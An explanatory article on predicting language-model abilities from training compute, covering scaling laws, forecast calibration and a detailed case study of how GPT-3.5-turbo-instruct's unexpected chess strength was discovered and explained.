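# Predicting what AI models can do from their training compute: how past forecasts held up

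## What it means to predict an ability from training compute

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve these predictions. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and since about 2020 developers have been able to estimate from the planned amount of arithmetic how good the predictions will become. But they usually want to know whether the finished model will have a particular ability, such as playing chess or solving problems from a mathematics contest, and forecasts of such abilities have a mixed record.

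### Counting the compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. For the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, a short formula approximates it:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the derivation. Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. A backward pass then calculates how to change each parameter to make the correct token more likely, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token.

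For example, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Its training compute was therefore 6 × (1.75×10^11) × (3×10^11), or about 3×10^23 FLOP.

The formula 6ND leaves out some computation, chiefly a part that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted all the operations for six models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, and their totals were within about 10% of 6ND. That is close enough for comparing models whose compute differs by factors of ten or a hundred.

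A recent model can be much smaller than an older one and still have used more training compute. *UberWeb* (2026) lists Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, at 8.6×10^23 FLOP. That is nearly three times GPT-3's compute, though Qwen3-4B is less than a fortieth of GPT-3's size. Some models, called mixture-of-experts models, use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and for these N counts only the active parameters.

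A more serious omission is post-training, meaning everything that happens to a model after it has learned to predict text. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates attempts at a problem and training reinforces the successful ones, takes additional compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) puts this at 8N or 10N operations per generated token, depending on the method. A 6ND estimate based only on the pretraining text leaves this compute out. That makes no difference for GPT-3, which had no post-training, but the missing compute may be substantial for a recent reasoning model.

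### From compute to loss

Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average, over many tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.30. Lower loss is better, but it cannot reach zero because the beginning of a sentence does not fully determine its end.

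A scaling law is a formula fitted to the losses of models that developers have already trained, so that they can estimate the loss of one they have not. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of model size, of data and of compute. Doubling the number of parameters, for instance, multiplied the loss by 0.95, provided there was enough data. A pure power law would eventually carry the loss to zero, so Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, worked with a version that has a floor:

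L = E + aC^(−b)

E is the irreducible loss, an estimate of the randomness in the text itself. The other term is the reducible loss, which more compute can shrink. The constants a and b come from the fit.

Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, split the reducible part in two, with one term for the limits of a finite model and another for the limits of finite data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

They fitted this to more than 400 models. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) still describes their fitting method as widely used, but the constants they published were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colors of a published figure, fitted the formula again and got a visibly better match. The original fitting program had stopped before it finished, and rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had done further damage. Their corrected version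 is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

and it implies that the best use of a budget is about twenty training tokens per parameter. At that ratio N and D both grow as the square root of C, so the formula reduces, very nearly, to the simple one above with b at about 0.18.

The corrected formula gives a loss of 2.31 at 10^21 FLOP, 2.03 at 10^23 and 1.91 at 10^25. The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.27, and the second, which takes a hundred times as much additional compute, lowers it by 0.12. The probability that the model typically assigns to the correct token rises from 10% to 13% to 15%.

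These decimals deserve some suspicion at the far end. A further refit, in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), used 217 of the DeepMind training runs, all below 10^21 FLOP, and put the floor E at 1.91, where Besiroglu and colleagues have 1.82 and the original has 1.69. Working out all three formulas at twenty tokens per parameter shows where the disagreement matters:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues | *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* |
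|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| 10^23 | 1.99 | 2.03 | 2.07 |
| 10^25 | 1.84 | 1.91 | 1.97 |

The three curves are almost indistinguishable near the data. Four orders of magnitude further on, their predicted losses differ by 0.13, which is more than the improvement the corrected formula predicts from the last hundredfold increase in compute. A careful fit therefore predicts loss well over a moderate distance, but the floor of such a curve is not a known constant of the English language.

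Abilities can keep improving even as the loss curve flattens. Henighan and colleagues trained models to generate images and then adapted them to classify images. Classification kept improving smoothly with model size even where the generative loss had almost reached its floor. They suggested that much of the meaning may lie in the last few bits. The evidence comes from small images, not text, but it is a good reason not to dismiss 0.12 as negligible.

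### The paradox

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known statement of the problem of predicting a model's abilities from its loss. Ganguli and colleagues, then at the AI company Anthropic, argued that large models' loss on a broad range of text improves predictably with the resources used in training, while their specific abilities "can't be predicted ahead of time." They thought that predictable loss makes it safe to invest in a larger model, so companies build one without knowing quite what it will be able to do. One of their examples was GPT-3's sudden competence at three-digit addition.

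Ganguli and colleagues explain that any one task is a tiny part of everything a model can produce, so performance on it can change abruptly while the whole changes smoothly, much as the weather on a given day is harder to predict than the average for the season. The analogy shows that the two are compatible, but not that any particular ability is unpredictable, since an ability might follow a smooth curve that nobody has yet thought to plot. Their claim is also limited to single tasks, though these are what people tend to ask about. On average, over many tasks, they found that lower loss goes with better performance.

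### Three questions

Much of the confusion about AI forecasts comes from mixing up three questions: how much compute developers will use and when, what a model trained with a given amount of compute will be able to do, and what people can get an existing model to do.

How much compute will be used for training, and when, depends on money, chips and electricity. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a forum post, gives a typical forecast that training compute would keep growing at its recent rate until 2026, when the first data-center campuses drawing a gigawatt for a single AI company were due for completion. Even an exactly correct forecast of this kind would not tell us what the resulting models could do.

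Elicitation means drawing abilities out of an existing model. The model's training compute is already fixed, but some of its abilities may be unknown because no one has yet supplied the input that brings them out. Ganguli and colleagues mention *AI Dungeon*, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3. With the right inputs, players could get the game to discuss any topic, which gave them access to nearly all of GPT-3 through a product designed for one purpose.

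The paradox bears on the question between these two, which is what a given amount of compute will yield. In practice, forecasts rarely isolate this question. A forecast that the best model will reach a certain score by a certain date depends on both how much compute developers buy and what that compute yields, so an error about either could make it fail. Likewise, a model may do poorly on a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers prompted it badly.

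### The two-step forecast

Forecasters usually predict an ability from compute by first predicting the model's loss. Suppose a developer has trained a series of small models, the largest with 10^21 FLOP, and is planning one with 10^23. The developer fits a scaling law to the small models and uses it to predict the large model's loss, say 2.03. The developer then takes a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems, and plots each small model's score (the share of problems it gets right) against its loss. A curve fitted to these points, usually S-shaped because a score cannot exceed 100%, gives the predicted score at a loss of 2.03. Some forecasters replace general loss with the loss on correct answers to the test problems. Others fit scores directly to compute, without predicting loss.

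The second step is less reliable than the first. The planned model's loss is lower than that of any model in the plot, so the curve has to extend past its data, as the scaling law did, but it predicts a noisier quantity. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues trace part of the noise on multiple-choice tests to the probability that models assign to the wrong answers (*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, 2024).

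Both steps also assume that the large model will be a bigger version of the small ones and otherwise the same. That holds a number of things constant. The training data must not change, since the constants in a scaling law belong to a particular body of text and a particular way of cutting it into tokens. The division of compute between size and data must follow the same rule throughout. DeepMind's own models show what happens otherwise. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla, with about the same compute, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and Hoffmann and colleagues report that it scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than seven points above Gopher. The corrected formula puts the difference in loss between them at less than 0.03. (Chinchilla also had a better optimizer, so the division of compute may not deserve all the credit.)

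Prompting also has to stay the same. GPT-3 scored 76% on a test of guessing the last word of a passage when it saw no examples first, and 86% when it saw several. Post-training and inference compute, the computation a model spends while answering, have to stay the same too, and both have changed a great deal recently. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and models that reason at length before answering all arrived within a few months, at about the time that three of its four measures of progress sped up. The fourth, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The timing doesn't show which of the three changes caused the speedup, but a forecast fitted to earlier models would not have accounted for any of them.

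Loss is a poor guide to benchmark scores across model families with different post-training. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 reasoning models from six such families by their loss on ordinary web text and compared the ranking with their scores on six hard benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is evidence against applying a two-step forecast from one developer's models to another's, but not against making one within a single family.

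### Scoring a forecast

A useful forecast gives a range as well as a single number. The forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below the median, and a 90% interval should contain the outcome nine times in ten. Suppose the median forecast for next year's best score on some benchmark is 40%, with a 90% interval from 25% to 60%. A result of 45% would fall at about the 65th percentile of the forecast, meaning the forecaster gave a lower result about a 65% chance. A result of 62% would fall just above the 95th percentile.

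Taken alone, that second result is only weak evidence of a bad forecast. Even when a forecaster's probabilities are perfectly accurate, about one outcome in twenty lands above the 95th percentile, and people remember those outcomes better than the other nineteen. Three independent results in a row above the 95th percentile would be much stronger evidence that the forecasts were too low or the intervals too narrow, because an accurate forecaster would see that only once in 8,000 tries. But if one unforeseen change in training methods lifts the scores on three benchmarks in the same year, the three surprises are not independent and count as closer to one.

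It is easy to make an interval too narrow, even when calculating it rather than guessing. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that the exponent governing how fast model size should grow with compute lay between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow interval would have required about 600,000 training runs, and their own interval was about fifty times wider. An interval can also be too wide to be useful, such as a forecast of "between 5% and 95%", even though it will seldom be wrong.

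For chess, the natural outcome is a rating and not a share of problems solved. The Elo system assigns each player a number R such that the difference between two players' numbers gives the expected result of a game between them, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, a lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives about 0.91. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so a rating is meaningful only relative to the pool of opponents that produced it, and a rating of 1800 may reflect different strength on different websites. Unlike a benchmark score, an Elo rating has no maximum.

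## GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct at chess: what was expected and what happened

Chess is a convenient test for language models because players have long recorded their games as text, and a model can continue a list of moves as it would continue a sentence. Anyone can check whether the next move is legal, and enough games against opponents of known strength yield an Elo rating. Until September 2023, most people who had tried chess with OpenAI's models had concluded that the models couldn't play. OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct on September 18, and a user reported the same day that it played like a decent club player.

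### Training GPT-2 on game records

In *A Very Unlikely Chess Game* (2020), Scott Alexander describes asking the writer Gwern Branwen whether GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, could learn chess from written games. Branwen's collaborator Shawn Presser trained GPT-2 further on more than three million games between players rated above 2,000 and had a version running within a week. Presser began each prompt with a header that gave both players high ratings, to make strong moves more likely.

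Alexander, who plays chess about once every couple of years, beat GPT-2 in 26 moves. The model opened sensibly, then lost its queen by moving it to a5. A reader who analyzed the game pointed out that a black queen on a5 often gives check, because the white king tends to be at the far end of that diagonal. In this game White's queen was there instead, and it captured the black queen. Another reader remarked that GPT-2 was predicting how the game would continue, not trying to win, so if its opponent blundered, it might continue the game as one between two bad players and blunder too.

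A few months later, Noever, Ciolino and Kalin trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on 2.8 million games (*The Chess Transformer*, 2020). The model played recognizable openings, but about 10% of its moves were illegal, and in live play a standard chess library had to filter them out. One sample game follows a well-known line of the Sicilian Defense for eight moves, and then a white rook captures on a square that no white rook could reach. If each move independently had a 10% chance of being illegal, the model would play thirty legal moves in a row in only about one game in 24.

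Both projects trained a model specifically on chess, so they didn't show what a general model would pick up by itself. *Galactica* (2022), which introduced a language model for science, came closer. The model's pretraining data included 19,426 chess games, with the board drawn in plain characters after each move, and its developers tested whether it could find a checkmate in one move. The smallest of the five sizes tested, with 125 million parameters, found 0.54% of the mates. The largest, with 120 billion, found 3.03%, which was then the best result for any language model. On a logarithmic scale of model size, a straight line through those two scores would put a model a hundred times larger at about 5%.

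That would have been a poor forecast, though the reasons are clear only in hindsight. The number of games was tiny compared with the 2.8 million that Noever and colleagues used, and few chess games on the internet come with a drawing of the board after every move. The scores reflected this setup as much as model size.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4 in early 2023

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people had it play Stockfish, a leading chess program. The Spectator's *LLM chess* describes a "cascade of elementary blunders and illegal moves."

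GPT-4, released in March 2023, lasted longer. *A chess game against GPT-4*, a forum post from soon after the release, describes a game that went reasonably until move 31, when GPT-4 was in check with exactly one legal move and proposed three illegal ones. Commenters disagreed about how good these models were. One had automated hundreds of games against a weak Stockfish through OpenAI's API, and only about one in forty reached the end. Supplying a list of the legal moves after a failed attempt raised this to one in ten. Counting the abandoned games as losses, this commenter estimated a rating of about 550, but thought the play before the late middlegame looked more like 1,300 or 1,400. A second commenter, using a different prompt and a handful of games, estimated 1,400.

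Another forum user argued that ChatGPT had chess ability that the usual prompts failed to bring out. This user sent the complete game record with every turn instead of chatting about the game. The older ChatGPT model, GPT-3.5, then played at a rating of around 1,000 and usually made only legal moves for 20 to 30 turns. It checkmated Stockfish's lowest setting, rated around 850, in 22 moves. Against the next setting, it was winning easily until it tried to capture its own queen on move 33. Without the special prompt, the same model had stopped producing legal moves by move 8 in one game and move 14 in another.

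Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, bet on whether a large language model would beat a top grandmaster at chess by the end of 2028. In April 2023, Scott Alexander reported in *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* that they put the chance at 34%, and he thought the true chance was lower. He wrote that language models could "sort of" play chess but weren't very good yet.

### September 2023

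Grant Slatton (2023), a programmer, was among those who had given up on the idea. Earlier that month he had tried to build a chess bot on GPT-4, expecting it to reach a rating of about 1,000. He gave the model long instructions and descriptions of the board, and let it reason step by step. It lost badly to an engine that searched only one move ahead, and he announced that GPT-4 could not play chess.

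On September 18 he tried GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. It beat Stockfish at a setting he rated 1,700, lost respectably at the next setting, which he rated 2,000, and never attempted an illegal move. He estimated its strength at around 1,800.

Slatton had changed the prompt as well as the model. Someone had advised him to drop the explanations and stay close to a bare list of moves. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct made that easy, because it is a completion model. It continues whatever text it receives, whereas a chat model replies to a message. The text that Slatton and later testers supplied was the beginning of a game in Portable Game Notation (PGN), the standard format for chess records. A short prompt of this kind looks like this:

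```
[White "Carlsen, Magnus"]
[Black "Anand, Viswanathan"]
[Result "1-0"]
[WhiteElo "2870"]
[BlackElo "2775"]

1. e4 e5 2. Nf3
```

The lines in brackets give the players, the result and the ratings. The last line records that White moved a pawn to e4, Black replied with a pawn to e5, and White moved a knight to f3. The most likely next text is "Nc6", a black knight to c6, and that is the model's move. The tester then adds the opponent's reply and submits the whole record again. The prompt doesn't explain the rules or show the board, so to move legally the model has to infer the position of every piece from the list of moves alone.

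### The replications

A few games played by hand are weak evidence for a rating. Adam Karvonen automated the games and had the model play 150 against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4. His results also gave a rating of about 1,800. Of the model's roughly 8,000 moves, 99.7% were legal, and the longest game lasted 147 moves. Many of GPT-4's losses came from illegal moves.

Mathieu Acher ran the most thorough test, *Debunking the Chessboard* (2023), spending about $100 on several hundred games with four OpenAI models. The models mostly played Stockfish, at settings between roughly 1,300 and 2,000. Acher calculated ratings with the method of the international chess federation, FIDE, which takes the opponents' average rating and adjusts it for the score achieved against them. The ratings below count any game with an illegal move as a loss.

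| Model | Games against Stockfish | Games with an illegal move | Estimated Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct (completion) | 439 | 70 (16%) | 1,696 |
| GPT-4 (chat) | 94 | 30 (32%) | 1,305 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (chat) | 30 | 28 (93%) | too few legal games |
| text-davinci-003 (older completion model) | 52 | 51 (98%) | too few legal games |

The figure for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct includes games at a higher "temperature", a setting that makes the choice of each token more random. The rating was 1,742 at temperature zero and 1,519 at 0.8. Acher settled on 1,750, give or take 50, which would put a player in about the top 15% on the chess website Lichess. The margin is probably too narrow, because the ratings for Stockfish's weaker settings are themselves estimates, calibrated on a particular version of the program.

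An illegal move in 16% of games is consistent with Karvonen's finding that 99.7% of moves were legal. Acher also found that about 0.3% of moves were illegal, and at that rate roughly one fifty-move game in seven will contain at least one. In 49 of the 70 games with an illegal move, the model wrote "1-0", the notation for a win by White, instead of a move. It was nearly always playing Black when this happened, and nearly always losing, so the "1-0" could be read as a resignation. In a few other games it promoted a pawn without naming the new piece, or began writing a comment on the game. Only 1.4% of all games contained an illegal move that Acher thought no simple correction could fix, such as moving a piece that was shielding the king from check.

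Acher also checked whether the famous names in the header mattered. With a different header, which had lower ratings and partly invented players, the model's Elo rating was 1,752 instead of 1,742. The game-record format helped, but the names in it made no measurable difference.

Nicholas Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, connected GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct to Lichess so that anyone could play it. It made no illegal moves in at least a few thousand. The closest it came was a formatting problem: after an opponent castled kingside, written "O-O", the model added "-O", which changed the opponent's move to queenside castling. Carlini also tested it on several thousand puzzles taken from real games, giving it the full record of each game up to the puzzle. It solved one rated 2,600, which is very hard, but failed others that he considered trivial.

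Memorized games can't account for much of this. Carlini's games soon reached positions that had never appeared online. Acher started 73 games with ten random moves, which produce positions that no sensible player would reach, and the model made an illegal move in only two of them.

### What was surprising

Acher rated GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct about 390 Elo points above GPT-4 at chess, although GPT-4 was better at almost everything else people used language models for. Under the Elo formula, a gap of that size gives GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct an expected score of about 90% in games between them. A forecaster who had ranked OpenAI's models by general ability would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4 was the stronger player.

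However, this comparison uses the chat version of GPT-4, and nobody outside OpenAI could test its base model. The two models also received different prompts. Acher found that the chat models tended to answer a game record with explanations, so he sent them the moves as a series of messages and told them to play like a grandmaster. Part of the gap may therefore be due to elicitation.

Slatton thought that training for chat had damaged an ability that completion models keep. This explanation is incomplete, because text-davinci-003 is also a completion model and it made an illegal move in all but one of its games. Training data may also have contributed. OpenAI included games by players rated 1,800 or higher in GPT-4's pretraining data, according to an OpenAI paper that Willison (2024) quotes.

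OpenAI had not advertised the new model's chess ability, and the public was surprised when users discovered it by trying. The ability may not have surprised OpenAI, where someone already knew that a GPT model could play well. On August 11, more than a month before the release, Boris Power of OpenAI replied to a question on Twitter that nothing had been published and that the Elo was "around 1800." Slatton took this to be about GPT-4 and evidently hadn't believed it, since he wrote after his own games that he now did.

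### The suspicion of a hidden engine

Some people suspected that OpenAI had quietly connected the model to a chess engine. This was a simpler explanation, since engines have played better than any human for decades and connecting one would be easy. If OpenAI had done this, the model's play would be no evidence of what language models learn from text.

A chess engine would be unlikely to play as the model did. Carlini gave it the start of a game in which White brings out the king on the second move, a joke opening known as the Bongcloud. The best reply is to develop one's pieces. The model instead brought out its own king, which is one of the worst moves available but a common reply among people. A forum user walked White's king out to the third rank and then across to the edge of the board. The model copied every step with its own king and was checkmated on move nine.

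In his other, more systematic test, Carlini took positions from real games and used a program to find a different series of moves, legal but absurd, that led to exactly the same position. A chess engine chooses its move from the position and a few facts such as whether the king has already moved, so the rest of the game's history should matter little. The model did only half as well with the absurd history. Carlini suggests that the strange moves may resemble a game between weak players, whom the model then imitates, or may make it lose track of where the pieces are. Either problem would be natural in a system that predicts text, but an engine would have neither.

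The model's errors also suggest that it was not relaying moves from a chess engine. An engine doesn't move a pinned piece or stop to write a comment, and Acher observed the model doing both. In Fischer Random chess, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row, one user repeatedly got an illegal move as early as move two. Raising the temperature also lowered the model's rating by more than 200 Elo points, which would be hard to explain if an engine were choosing the moves.

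The suspicion that OpenAI attached a chess engine deserves little weight, though nobody outside the company could inspect the system to rule it out. OpenAI would have had to weaken the engine and add human habits and occasional illegal moves to disguise it. That would have been a lot of trouble for an ability the company didn't advertise, in a model less prominent than GPT-4.

### What anyone had predicted

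Hardly anyone had made a testable forecast in this case, though it is often cited as an example of failed forecasting. There seems to be no published prediction from before September 2023 of the Elo rating that a general language model would reach with a given amount of training compute. An outsider could not easily have made such a prediction with the two-step method, because OpenAI had not disclosed the training compute of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and the method also needs a series of comparable smaller models.

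People instead generalized from the models they had tried, which made illegal moves, and concluded that language models couldn't play chess. They were wrong about what these models could already do, because they mistook the performance of a few models under particular prompts for a limit on all language models.

The predictions people did make were about other things. Slatton's was the most definite, and it was too high. He expected a rating of about 1,000 from GPT-4 and got much less. A reader of the post about ChatGPT's hidden ability was 85% confident that no change to the prompt would stop the illegal moves, because they thought ChatGPT couldn't keep track of the board. A different model later could, but that doesn't refute a prediction about ChatGPT. Noever and colleagues had speculated in 2020 that a future GPT-2 or GPT-3 might play at a superhuman level, but they gave no date or probability.

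The Manifold market did have a probability and a deadline, but its threshold was far above anything that happened in 2023. It required a win against a grandmaster with a classical rating of at least 2,700. A player rated 1,800 should score about half a point in a hundred games against such an opponent, so a price of 34% for 2028 was equally compatible with a model playing at 1,800 in 2023 and with no model reaching that level. The discovery was a reason to raise the price, and Manifold's page for the market showed 67% by January 2025. The price was back down to 48% in March 2026, according to Manifold's *Will a large language model beat a super grandmaster playing chess*, and 42% in June, according to CoinRithm, a site that collects market prices.

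These prices depend on the market's rules and on whether a top grandmaster would agree to play, as well as on chess ability. The model may run many copies of itself in parallel, but it may not use a database of games or a chess engine, including one it writes itself. Both sides must play "blind", exchanging moves in notation. Some traders doubt that a top grandmaster would agree to play blind against a model strong enough to win. Magnus Carlsen has played ChatGPT blind, but one trader objected that he did so only when he was in no danger of losing. The models' playing strength is also still an obstacle. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (October 2026) rated a language model trained for chess at 2,697 on the Lichess scale, and rated two general-purpose models lower, Sol by more than 600 points and Gemini by more than 450.

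## What sets chess strength when training compute is held fixed

GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct played much better chess than GPT-4 in 2023, although it belonged to an earlier generation and OpenAI had presumably used far less compute to train it. Something other than training compute must explain the difference. The cleanest experiment would be to retrain one of these models with a single factor changed, but only OpenAI could do that. Outsiders have instead varied the prompts given to finished models, which keeps training compute fixed, or trained small networks only on chess, which lets them control every factor.

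### Four explanations

In November 2024 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight had 13 language models play Stockfish at its lowest setting. According to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024), every model received the same instructions to act as a chess grandmaster, use standard notation and choose its next move. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct did well and all the others did badly.

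The poor results included base models from other companies, which had never had chat training. That surprised Rauno, in *Rauno's Shortform*, a forum thread, who had assumed since 2023 that base models in general could play decent chess. Rauno lists the four explanations that Dynomight proposed:

- Large base models can play chess, but instruction tuning destroys the ability.
- GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct saw more chess games in training.
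- Some transformer architectures suit chess better than others.
- Different types of training data compete, so a model needs a large enough share of chess in its data to learn the game.

A commenter in the thread objected that Dynomight had given the base models instructions, when the usual way to test a base model is to give it text to continue. The base models may therefore have been better at chess than they looked.

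### Chess games in the training data

The best evidence about OpenAI's data is in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), an OpenAI paper about training strong models with supervision from weaker ones. Its appendix states that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN, and only games whose players were rated 1,800 or higher. A model that predicts game records imitates the players, and most players are far weaker than 1,800, so unfiltered records would mostly teach it to play at a lower level.

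The passage is about GPT-4 and doesn't give the number of games. It is reasonable to guess that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct learned from the same records, since OpenAI developed both models within a short time.

The model's rating of about 1,750 is probably close to the filter's 1,800 by coincidence. The filter set 1,800 as a minimum, so the average player in the data must have been stronger. Junkin and Nathanson (2025), in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, argue that the skill of whoever produced the games limits the skill of a model trained on them. But *Transcendence* (2024) describes networks that played better than any of the players whose games they had learned from, because always choosing the most probable move filters out the errors that individual players make.

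The forum post *OpenAI seems to train on >1% chess* estimates how much chess was in OpenAI's training data by having base models write documents from an empty prompt. Over many samples, these documents should roughly reflect the mixture the model learned from. Chess games made up 4% of the documents from davinci-002, a base model that OpenAI released in 2023, and 1% of those from the smaller babbage-002. A game record is shorter than most documents, so the share of tokens would be lower, perhaps 1% or less. OpenAI may have added the chess in a later round of training.

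Other companies' models had not played chess well by then, and Willison thinks the game records in OpenAI's training data explain the difference. That fits Dynomight's results, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI's older text-davinci-003 constantly made illegal moves. Either OpenAI added most of the game records after training that model, or the records were not enough without some other change.

### Chat tuning and the prompt

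Instruction tuning doesn't necessarily destroy chess ability, since GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct was instruction-tuned and can still play. Hackaday points out that OpenAI classes it as an InstructGPT model, meaning one tuned heavily with human feedback. It differs from ChatGPT's models in that it is a completion model.

A week after the first comparison, Dynomight tried to get GPT-4o, a chat model, to play better chess. According to Willison, the prompt changes that helped most were including three examples of a request with the expected answer and having GPT-4o write out the entire game so far before giving its next move. Dynomight called the second change "regurgitation". With these changes, GPT-4o played almost as well as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct.

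Regurgitation, where the model repeats the game so far before giving its next move, probably works because the text just before the new move then looks like the PGN files in GPT-4o's pretraining data. More information does not always help, however. Dynomight found that giving the model a list of its legal moves made it play worse.

GPT-4o's training did not change, so the improvement came entirely from elicitation. Chat tuning had therefore hidden much of the model's ability without removing it. The same effect may explain why GPT-4 played poorly in 2023.

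Chat tuning may still reduce a model's chess ability somewhat. *Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) tested two versions of ChessGPT, a 3-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained further on chess games and writing about chess. On positions from checkmate puzzles, the base version found a correct move 28% of the time and the chat version 21%. With ten tries per position, these rates rose to 59% and 38%, widening the gap from 7 to 21 percentage points. A better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

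Elicitation also has limits. For *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned base models from the GPT-4 family on chess puzzles. Some training was useful because the answer to a puzzle is the best move, which may not be what a player chose in a recorded game. Training on easy puzzles raised the models' average score across all the test puzzles but did not improve their results on hard ones, rated 2,000 or higher. The easy puzzles evidently taught the models what kind of answer to give, but that was not enough for them to find the difficult moves.

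Dynomight's original claim that instruction tuning destroys chess ability is wrong, but a weaker version still holds, in which the chat format hides the ability and some tuning harms it. The amount of chess in the training data is still the best explanation for the gap between companies' models. Networks trained only on chess are better evidence about the effects of architecture and of competition between types of data.

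### Networks trained only on chess

In *Chess-GPT's Internal World Model* (2024), Adam Karvonen describes training a network with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in PGN records of chess games. He trained Chess-GPT on no other text and never gave it the rules or showed it a board. After a day of training on four consumer graphics cards, it played at a rating of about 1,300, and its moves were nearly always legal. Karvonen could also identify the piece on each square from the network's internal activations with about 99% accuracy, so the network tracked the board's state.

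Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to reproduce the chess engine Stockfish's estimates of the chance of winning after each possible move in a position. The training data contained about 15 billion of these estimates. To play, the network scores every legal move and picks the best. Unlike a conventional engine, it doesn't look ahead by trying out sequences of moves. In fast games against people on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level.

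The formula C ≈ 6ND shows how little compute this took. Ruoss and colleagues trained for 10 million steps, each on 4,096 examples of 79 tokens, or about 3.2 trillion tokens in all:

C ≈ 6 × (2.7×10^8) × (3.2×10^12) ≈ 5×10^21 FLOP

GPT-3's training used about 3×10^23 FLOP, or sixty times the estimate for the chess network. Some of the network's strength comes from the compute Stockfish used to label the positions, which the estimate leaves out.

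Junkin and Nathanson came closest to varying the data while holding training compute fixed. They trained two 1.3-billion-parameter networks from scratch for the same number of steps with the same batch size. One learned from about a billion game records in PGN. The other learned from positions labeled with Stockfish's best move and written in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), a short code that lists the pieces on the board row by row. The network trained on positions chose Stockfish's top move over 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the one trained on game records. It was also stronger by at least 500 Elo points, and a 500-point gap gives the stronger player an expected score of about 95%.

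Junkin and Nathanson attribute the 500-point difference to the notation. A network that reads a list of moves must reconstruct the board before choosing a move, while FEN supplies the board directly. That is plausible, but the difference also includes the effects of two other changes. The network that read positions was trained on a best move for every example, while many moves in the game records came from deliberately weakened engines. It could also look at the whole input at once, while the other network could only look back at earlier tokens.

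A third model in the same experiment bears on what general pretraining is worth. Junkin and Nathanson took a Llama model from Meta, also with 1.3 billion parameters, and trained it on the same positions. It reached a rating of about 2,630, slightly below the network that had started from scratch. Llama had all the compute of its text pretraining behind it and gained no visible advantage in chess. (It could only look back at earlier tokens, which may have cost it a little.)

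Tokenization mattered more. With their usual tokenizers, Llama and a smaller model called Pythia failed to learn the game at all. The tokenizers merged neighboring characters in the FEN code, so a pawn next to a king could become the single token "pk". Once Junkin and Nathanson split the code into single characters, both models trained normally. No estimate based on training compute would have distinguished the failed run from the one that reached 2,630.

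These experiments suggest that Dynomight's architecture hypothesis explains little. Fairly ordinary transformers learn chess well from suitable data, and letting them attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones made only a small difference. But OpenAI hasn't published enough about its models to rule the hypothesis out.

Competition between types of data is harder to test, but simple arithmetic shows why the share of chess could matter so much. If chess makes up 1% of the tokens in a training run the size of GPT-3's, about 3×10^21 FLOP go to chess. Junkin and Nathanson trained each network for about three weeks on two Nvidia A100 chips, which could have performed only 1.1×10^21 operations in that time at their theoretical peak. The comparison is rough, because a larger model sees fewer games for the same compute. If chess makes up 0.01% of the tokens, only 3×10^19 FLOP go to chess. Two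 general models with identical training compute could easily differ a hundredfold in how much of it went into chess, and developers rarely publish that share.

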